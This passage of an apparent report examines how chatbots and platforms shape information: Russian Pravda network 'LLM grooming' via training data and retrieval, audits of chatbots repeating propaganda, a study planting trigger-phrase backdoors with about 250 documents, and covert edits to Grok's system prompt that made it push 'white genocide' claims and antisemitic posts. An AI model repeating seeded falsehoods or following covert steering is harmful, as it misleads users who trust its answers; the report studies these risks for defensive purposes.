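One of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month, against an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. In their paper on swarms, Schroeder and colleagues also point to clumsy page design and articles duplicated across hundreds of domains, and infer that the main audience is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI developers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", as its researchers explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

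A site with few readers may also just be a failure, or the work of a contractor paid by volume. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

The best evidence of intent comes from other Russian operators. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a roundtable there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian contractor, describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The agency also planned to edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting. Neither Dougan's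 talk nor the documents came from TigerWeb, so they show that the idea was circulating in Russia but not that it explains the Pravda sites.

### Two ways into an answer

Source seeding can work through a model's training text or through the pages a chatbot retrieves. Suppose somebody publishes the false report that the grain port has reopened. To reach a user through training, the report has to clear several hurdles:

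1. A crawler copies the page into a collection that developers use.
2. The page survives the developer's filters, which usually remove duplicates and low-quality text.
3. The model learns the claim even though other pages in the collection contradict it.
4. Later training, in which the developer corrects the model's answers, leaves the claim in place.
5. A user asks a question that brings it out.

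There is good evidence for the first step. Nelly P. reports that the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, found around 40,000 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. That is under 2% of the 2.4 million articles that CheckFirst has collected from the network's English hub alone. The articles' presence in the archive is not evidence that any model learned a false claim from them.

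The false report reaches a user through retrieval only if the chatbot runs a search, the search engine has indexed the report and ranks it high for the user's question, and the model relies on it rather than on the port authority's statement. A single page can be enough, and it can take effect the day it appears, whereas a page in training data has no effect until the developer releases a new model. For a port closure that lasts a week, only retrieval matters. VIGINUM found that the Pravda network uses search engine optimisation, techniques that raise a page's position in search results.

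False claims can also reach chatbots through sites that people trust. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), based on research with CheckFirst, reports more than 1,900 links to the network in 44 language versions of Wikipedia. It also reports that 153 Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X, referred to Pravda sites. If a Wikipedia editor has copied a claim from a Pravda site, a chatbot can pick it up from Wikipedia without opening the Pravda site.

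### Why one audit found 34% and another 5%

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, published the best-known test in March 2025. Its analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. They asked about the claim neutrally in the "innocent" prompt, assumed it was true in the "leading" prompt, and tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation in the "malign" prompt. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and did neither in 18.22%.

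Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower figure in their test on 22 April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim.

Much of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of the ten chatbots repeated as fact that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network. He had not, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues asked, "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which doesn't assume that he did, and requested a yes or no followed by an explanation. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were also malign, meaning that they asked for propaganda. Writing it is a real fault in a chatbot, but it doesn't show that seeded pages misled the chatbot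 or that it would mislead an ordinary user.

The two teams also counted differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, but under NewsGuard's published rules, flagged claims count as debunks. Their complaint that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts is stronger, because outsiders need the list to repeat the test.

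The results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers, about 12%, linked to Pravda stories that spread false claims. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links of any kind in 34 of 416 answers, or 8%, and only four of those answers used the links to support a false claim. Nearly all the links came from Copilot. Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, but never cited a Pravda site. Citations are a poor guide to whether a chatbot will repeat a falsehood. A chatbot that repeats a claim found on Pravda sites may also have picked it up elsewhere, since the network copies everything it publishes.

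The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, measured citations of a wider group of sources. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), its analysts asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. Nearly 18% of the 300 answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, including state media and sites tied to its intelligence agencies. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones and 24% for "malicious" ones, such as a request for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. These figures do not measure false answers, because an answer can cite the Russian foreign ministry to report the ministry's position. Only two links led to the Pravda network, so its copies added almost nothing to the reach of Russian state sources in this test.

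Later tests don't show a clear trend. In May 2025 chatbots repeated or failed to debunk Pravda claims 24% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), compared with 52% in March. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news, not limited to Russian ones, repeated them more than 28% of the time.

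In late April 2026, Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude on ten recent pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated a claim in three of 20 answers to innocent and leading prompts and in two of ten answers to malign ones, citing RT and three Pravda sites. The researchers call this a sharp deterioration, because in earlier audits Claude had cited Russian state-affiliated sources in only 4% of answers to similar prompts. With 20 prompts, though, a single answer changes the rate by five percentage points. The claims had first spread between January and April, so they almost certainly reached Claude through retrieval.

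For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots in July 2026 30 neutral and leading questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time, and left them entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

| Test | Answers | Style of question | What the testers counted | Result |
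|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 from ten chatbots | Neutral, leading and malign | False claim repeated, even with a caveat | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from four chatbots | Neutral | False claim confirmed | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 from four chatbots | Neutral, biased and malicious | Russian state-attributed source cited | 18% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 30 from Claude | Neutral, leading and malign | False pro-Kremlin claim repeated | 17% |
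| NPR, July 2026 | 180 from six chatbots | Neutral and leading | No clear debunking | About 25% |

All of these testers chose questions about known falsehoods or disputed subjects, so their results are weak evidence of how often people get Russian propaganda when they ask their own questions, as a Google spokesperson pointed out to NPR. Web traffic gives a rough clue. Chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned pro-Kremlin media in the last quarter of 2025, according to 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*, a second-hand Ukrainian account. The large Russian sites get hundreds of millions of views from other sources. But traffic figures leave out everyone who read the chatbot's answer and didn't click a link.

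### Data voids

A data void is a question that few reliable pages address, so unreliable ones fill the results. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain the Pravda links in their test better than deliberate manipulation does. They asked three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the answers contained a Pravda link. All 34 answers with such links were responses to the ten more obscure questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all types of question.

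This is good evidence that the network has not displaced reliable reporting where it exists. It is weaker evidence against manipulation, because manipulators may have planted the bad pages that chatbots use when there is a data void. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a manipulator would concentrate on neglected subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of what Western media cover. But a network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids without targeting them. Links in answers also can't establish what a model learned in training.

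Some voids last only a few hours. Just after the crane collapses, there may be one accurate report and a dozen false ones, but by the next day the port authority and several news agencies will have published the facts.

### A few documents or most of a language

Training data is harder to correct than search results. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many planted documents it takes to alter a model. It took about 250, regardless of the model's size or the amount of clean text around them, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The researchers planted a trigger phrase that made a model produce gibberish, which is a narrower result than the Czech article's claim that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model.

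A false belief is probably much harder to plant than a response to a trigger phrase. Ordinary pages don't contain the trigger phrase, so nothing in the training data competes with what the model learns about it, while a false claim about Zelensky competes with every accurate article about him. The study undermines the idea that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, but it doesn't show that the 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl have changed what any chatbot tells people about Ukraine.

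A government that controls most of the news in a language can do more than an outside operator, because it can also suppress competing accounts. In a Nature study of state media in training data, Waight, Yuan, Roberts, Stewart and colleagues asked chatbots about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. NPR reports that the answers in Chinese were more favourable, and that the researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers think Beijing's control of the media has given it some influence over chatbots' answers in Chinese, apart from the censorship of Chinese companies' chatbots.

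Chatbots' answers could also differ between languages because people who write in Chinese may hold different views from people who write in English. Even so, this kind of state influence is closer to information dominance than anything the Pravda network has achieved. It comes from years of newspapers and official websites, and a rival could offset it only by producing a comparable amount of text in the same language. But the influence is incomplete, because anyone who can ask the same question in English may get an answer less flattering to the state.

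### Filters, ratings and better sources

The simplest defence against seeded pages is to filter search results before the model reads them. The software compares each page's address with a list of unreliable sites and removes any matches. It can also use source ratings to move low-scoring pages down the results instead of removing them. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100.

Filters of this kind miss material that appears on other sites. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. New Pravda domains keep appearing, and even a filter that caught them all would let through the Telegram channels and state media that the network copies. Marc Faddoul, who runs the nonprofit AI Forensics,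 told Marchl and colleagues that articles about the Pravda sites could even raise them in search results, because search engines treat links to a page as a sign of its importance.

Maristany de las Casas recommends that AI companies maintain a shared list of state-attributed sources and either block or clearly label them. Labels would still let users find out what the Russian government claims. They would also improve on current practice, since Alyukov and colleagues found only one answer that explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. But a shared list is risky because one mistake by its editors, or one government's pressure on them, would affect what every participating chatbot can use.

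The law gives companies little guidance. Maristany de las Casas asks the European Commission to clarify how the EU's sanctions on Russian media apply when a chatbot cites those outlets. Centrum.cz reports that nobody is directly liable for disinformation that an AI system spreads, although providers must be transparent and reduce the risk.

Filters also can't supply the missing facts. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers on the same claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organisations to fill data voids in advance, and pass warnings about these voids to chatbots.

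Until someone publishes a reliable report on a subject, a chatbot's best answer may be that none exists. NewsGuard counted such answers as failures in its May 2025 score, along with falsehoods. But the flour mill's buyer is far better off with that answer than with a confident statement that the port is open, because a buyer who knows the facts are uncertain has a reason to phone the port.

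## X and Grok under one owner

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, and his company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that X users can question in public by tagging it under a post. He can change which posts people see and rewrite the chatbot's instructions, whereas an outsider who seeds pages can only hope that a chatbot will read them. Someone who sees a post on X claiming that the grain port has reopened, and asks Grok whether it is true, is relying on systems controlled by the same owner for both the post's ranking and the answer.

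### How a feed puts posts in order

A feed algorithm first gathers candidate posts and then gives each one a score. A model estimates, from what the user has done before, how likely that user is to like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results. In a simplified feed that counts only likes and replies, the formula is:

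score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply)

Suppose three posts about the port could appear at the top of somebody's feed. The company raises the weight of a reply from 1 to 10 and keeps the weight of a like at 1.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency's report of the closure | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
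| Photograph of the fallen crane | 8% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Angry post about who let the crane rust | 4% | 5% | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The order reverses, so the agency's report drops from first to last. Nobody has deleted a post or written a rule about ports. The company may have raised the weight on replies because they keep people on the site, or because it wanted to bury the agency's reports. The user's feed would look the same either way.

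X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform, according to the notes X (2026) published with its code. A transformer, the type of neural network chatbots use, then ranks them all. X adapted it from Grok-1, an early Grok model. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to release the code within seven days and to release it again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. X published it on 20 January, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported, and an update on 15 May added a version of the ranking process that outsiders can run.

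The published code does not appear to include the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. The code also omits the user data, which is sensitive, and the live feed probably runs on a more specialised model. An outsider can therefore learn that replies count, but not whether their weight is 1 or 10. Even with the weights, an outsider could not rule out a political tilt by reading the code. X has replaced hand-written rules with the model's own predictions, as PPC Land notes, so a tilt could come from what the model has learned without appearing in any line of code.

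### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers can still test how the feed affects the people who use it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 76% were using the default algorithmic feed, and 24% had chosen the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, with equal odds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

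The researchers compared people who had to switch feeds with people who began on the same feed and stayed on it. They did this separately for switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and for switches in the other direction.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. About 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points more likely to view Ukraine's president negatively, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right, a small effect that is roughly enough to move a person from the middle of the sample to the 55th percentile. Party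 loyalty did not change, and neither did affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these opinions. A shortage of participants can't explain this, because that comparison included 3,759 people and the other only 1,206.

One possible explanation is the accounts that people followed. Among people who began on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, about 12% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, against 8% of those who did not. On the chronological feed, posts by conservative accounts would be 60% more common for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. They had chosen to follow some of the accounts the algorithm suggested, and would still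 be following them after they switched it off.

A browser extension also recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up about a third of both. The share of posts by news organisations differed much more, falling from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one. The share by political activists rose from 22% to 27%. For anyone trying to correct a false report, the loss of news may matter more than the tilt to the right. The agency's report on the port would be less than half as likely to appear in the algorithmic feed as in the chronological one, although official accounts, such as a port authority's, had nearly the same share of both feeds.

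The experiment's results may not apply to all users or to X's current feed. People who choose the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, such as wanting more control, so they may react differently to the same posts. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in opinion, while Democrats' views barely changed. The experiment predates the feed that X now builds on Grok's technology.

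The tilt also doesn't prove that Musk ordered it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. An algorithm that promotes popular posts can favour one side because that side's posts get more reactions.

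### Why Facebook's feed seemed to have no effect

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. Related studies also found no effect on attitudes from the large amount of like-minded content on Meta's platforms.

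Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and that on X this had no effect either. If an algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, switching it off for a few weeks can't reveal its earlier effect on them. Their explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, since leaving cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm. But nobody has shown that switching Facebook's algorithm on would have changed opinions in 2020, and the two companies' algorithms could have different effects.

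The results also depend on what is measured. X users whose opinions changed kept their party loyalties and their feelings about the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues change faster than political identities, which may take much longer to change than an experiment lasts.

However, changing the right part of the feed can shift feelings about the other party within a short experiment. Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which Science published in November 2025. They used a browser extension to move posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds, and this changed affective polarisation. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer of these posts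 rated their anger about 4.7 points lower on a 100-point scale than a control group did, and their sadness 3.3 points lower. Those who saw more rated their anger 4.9 points higher and their sadness 4.6 points higher.

A chronological feed changes nearly everything a user sees at once, so some of the changes may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed how prominent one kind of post was without changing the rest of the ranking. Their experiment is more relevant to an owner who wants to influence people, because it resembles changing a single ranking weight. They did it from outside the company with a browser extension, which suggests that the platform could do it easily.

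### Edits to Grok's instructions

An owner can influence a chatbot more directly by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation and that users don't normally see. Edits take effect immediately and require no new training. Three edits to Grok's system prompt became public in 2025.

In February, users got Grok to show its instructions and found one to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. After users pointed it out, xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

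A statement from xAI, quoted by Gizmodo, said that the second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about the country's white minority, in answers to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such question, from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. The next day xAI said that it had reversed an "unauthorized modification" and that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI promised new checks on employees who edit the prompt but did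 not say what had happened to those responsible.

xAI then began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That month Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the edit of 14 May was the cause.

In early July, xAI itself told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and still only predict the next word. He said the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce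 toxic content.

### Steering that nobody would notice

Hall's point suggests a limit on an owner's control. A company that tries to shift a chatbot slightly in one political direction may embarrass itself publicly instead. The May and July edits both produced answers so strange that users complained and xAI reversed course.

But people know about these edits because of that same strangeness. Users spotted the February edit only because Grok would reveal its instructions. If a chatbot's owner told it to prefer certain sources only on questions about a trade dispute, the answers would be fluent and relevant, and few users would have reason to complain. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such steering happens, for the same reason that the influence operations AI companies catch may not be typical.

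None of these episodes proves that Musk ordered an edit. xAI blamed its own staff for the first two, and outsiders have no good way to check. Who was responsible matters little to users, because a chatbot that one employee can redirect is open to covert steering in either case. Publishing the prompts lets people see some changes and object to them, but it doesn't prove that the published prompts are the ones in use or show what a company teaches a model during training. A better check would be for outsiders to ask the same few hundred questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers. A slow change, spread over several versions of a model, could still pass for ordinary development.

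Musk's position on X meets the first condition for information dominance, access, more fully than any outside operator's. His reach is more limited. Gauthier and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of American adults named social media as their main source of news, and X is only one of several platforms. Users who distrust Grok can also turn to another chatbot or a newspaper. The influence found in the experiment could last, because people kept following the accounts they had started to follow, but they could still read corrections elsewhere.

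### What the EU has decided about X

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to society, and the European Commission can investigate and fine them. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025, in the first non-compliance decision under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches. X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users about who was behind an account, its public archive of advertisements was too hard to search, and it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. None of these breaches concerns how X ranks posts or what Grok tells people.

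In September 2025 the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. On 26 January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The immediate reason was that users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, with Grok. The Commission also extended its earlier investigation of X's feed to cover the switch to a ranking system based on Grok, The Decoder reported.

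Neither investigation had led to a decision by early December 2026. X's three annual risk reports don't mention Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely related to it. If X could leave Grok out, an owner could combine ranking posts and answering questions on one platform without having to assess the risks of the combination.

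Musk first responded to the fine with "Bullshit" and soon called for the EU to be abolished, according to heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. On 16 February 2026, Musk, X and xAI Holdings each challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and complained of procedural errors and signs of bias, in a statement quoted by Bitdefender. In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. It accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and would defend the fine in court.

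On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix two of the three breaches by improving its advertising archive and giving researchers free access to public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit measures, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

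Better access would make covert changes to the feed easier to find, but only if it includes the right data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) compared what Instagram and TikTok show users with what they give researchers. Instagram's minimum follower numbers alone excluded 49% of the posts users had seen. TikTok gave researchers only 32 of the 186 data fields it sends to a user's browser. The missing fields on both platforms included markers for posts the company had pushed down the feed, which someone looking for covert steering would need.

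X's plan doesn't rule out similar gaps. It promises "appropriate volumes of data" without saying how much that is. X will also state that its terms don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape (automatically copy) public posts, but it hasn't promised not to block them by technical means. Bekavac and Palmieri want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see.

The Commission has gone further with TikTok's feed. In preliminary findings in November 2026, it suggested that TikTok might stop using viewing time to recommend videos, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic 'Rabbit Holes'*. In terms of the port example, that would set one weight to zero and let TikTok choose the others.

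## Google, ChatGPT and answers in place of web pages

Google and OpenAI increasingly give people a single text in place of the web pages it draws on, whereas users of X see separate posts and can compare them, whatever their order. Google offers AI Overviews, which are summaries above the ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. In May 2026 it announced that it would combine them in one AI Search, according to CNA's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*.

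### How software builds an AI answer

Suppose the flour mill's buyer asks AI Mode or ChatGPT whether the grain port is open. If the system draws on the web, it usually answers in five steps, and at each step it makes a choice that the buyer used to make.

| Step | What happens | What the buyer used to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Software turns the question into one or more searches | Which words to search for |
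| Retrieval | A search engine finds matching pages | Whether to look further down the results |
| Selection | Software passes a few pages or passages to the model | Which pages to open |
| Synthesis | The model writes one text from them | Whom to believe when pages disagree |
| Citation | Software attaches links to some of the sources | Which source to rely on or quote |

Synthesis, where the model combines sources into one answer, probably makes the most difference. If the port authority's page announces a week's closure and a shipping blog reports that the port has reopened, the model may mention the conflict, drop one of the pages, or blend them into "the port has partly reopened", which neither source claims. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) warn that a single interface for searching, filtering and summarising gives people fewer chances to judge how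 far to trust what they read.

Engineers at the company set general rules, such as how many pages the model reads, but nobody picks the pages for the buyer's question. Changing one rule can affect millions of answers at once, much like changing a weight in a feed's ranking algorithm.

A publisher's article can also contribute to an answer without a search. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, covers the use of publishers' work for training, fine-tuning (adjusting a trained model) and grounding (supplying a model with retrieved pages). Of these, only grounding gives the software a particular page to link to.

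### How many people a few companies reach

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority estimates that Google handles more than 90% of the country's searches, according to The Tech Portal's *UK orders Google to change AI search rules* (2026). Because one figure is a number of people and the other is a share of searches, comparing them doesn't show which company has more influence over what people learn.

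According to Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, 24% of people used AI-powered search and retrieval tools every week as of December 2025, a share that had doubled within a year. Among those aged 18 to 24, it was 40%. Far fewer people use chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2025, 7% said they had done so in the past week, as did 15% of those under 25. These figures leave out people who searched Google and read the AI Overview because it was at the top of the page.

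Businesses rely on even fewer suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of business use of language models in 2025. A bank's help assistant and a grain trader's research tool may therefore run on the same model under different names.

### Fewer clicks

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. The summaries may not explain the whole gap, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, and people may click less after those questions anyway.

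In June 2026 Google began showing some publishers how often their pages appeared in its AI features, and on 31 August it extended this to all sites. It did not include clicks until 1 December, when it began releasing them worldwide, two days before a deadline the CMA had set for the UK. International Business Times Australia's *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) describes an independent check of ten sites over the 30 days to 28 November. On average, 2.7% of a site's appearances in AI features led to a click, compared with 7.1% in regular web search. Lily Ray, a search consultant, often found click rates of 13% to 21% for login pages, free tools and giveaways, but close to zero for definitions and best-of lists. A report that a port is shut is probably closer to a definition, since one sentence tells most readers all they need.

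Google replies that AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. It says that half the sites that appear in these features daily get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall, and that nearly a third of the clicks take people to sites they had not visited in the past year. Google published no data or method for the last figure.

Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, tested Google's claim about click-through rates on websites he has access to, and it did not hold for most of them. He says these sites are not a fair sample of the web. His result and Google's claim could both be right, because Google counts every site equally, so a small site with a popular free tool counts as much as a national newspaper.

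Publishers can't tell from click-through rates how many visits they have lost. In Digiday's *The anatomy of publishers’ Google AI click-data dilemma*, Chris Dicker, who runs the publisher Candr Media, said that one of his sites had half the click-through rate of a year earlier. Its clicks had held up reasonably well, but the rate fell because the site appeared in results much more often. Publishers want to know how many people would have visited if Google had shown no AI answer.

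*Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of AI Overviews and AI Mode to see what would happen. By the site's estimate, these features had supplied about 21% of its clicks from Google, but its regular listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out, so its net loss may have been less than 21%. This is only one site, and it opted out while its competitors stayed in. If every site opted out, Google would have nothing to summarise, and the results could be very different.

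In France, Google launched both features on 22 July 2026. Five organisations of publishers and digital marketers compared traffic before and after that date and found that it had generally fallen, by amounts that varied widely between sites, according to Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google*. The organisations have not published the figures. Other changes at the same time, including the August holidays, may also have affected traffic.

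ChatGPT seems to send publishers even fewer readers than Google's AI features do. Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally* cites an OpenAI report that put ChatGPT's click-through rate generally below 1%, though OpenAI and Google may measure it differently.

### A local paper's visits and income

A hypothetical newspaper near the grain port has pages that appear in Google's results 10 million times a month, and it earns £20 in advertising for every 1,000 visits. Google then starts answering 40% of those searches with AI. The example uses the average click-through rates from the ten-site check.

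| | Appearances | Click-through rate | Visits | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 million | 7.1% | 710,000 | £14,200 |
| After, ordinary results | 6 million | 7.1% | 426,000 | £8,520 |
| After, AI answers | 4 million | 2.7% | 108,000 | £2,160 |
| After, total | 10 million | | 534,000 | £10,680 |

The paper loses a quarter of its visits and £3,520 a month, or about £42,000 a year, roughly the cost of employing a reporter. To make up the loss, it would need to appear in AI answers about 10.5 million times instead of 4 million. If its AI click-through rate were near zero, as Ray found for definitions, it would lose 40% of its visits.

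Sending someone to look at the crane costs the same throughout. Şimşek argues that this will lead to too little original reporting, especially by small and independent publishers, and that AI answers will get worse because they depend on it. Payments from AI companies may not fill the gap, since most licensing deals go to large publishers that can afford to negotiate them.

Some publishers also earn money by selling companies a better chance of appearing in AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimisation. One publishing executive told Digiday that these customers don't care about visits and want "influence on the actual paragraph of the answer". The practice resembles source seeding, but it is commercial and mostly open. It also gives news publishers a reason other than reaching readers to stay in AI answers.

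### Errors in answers about the news

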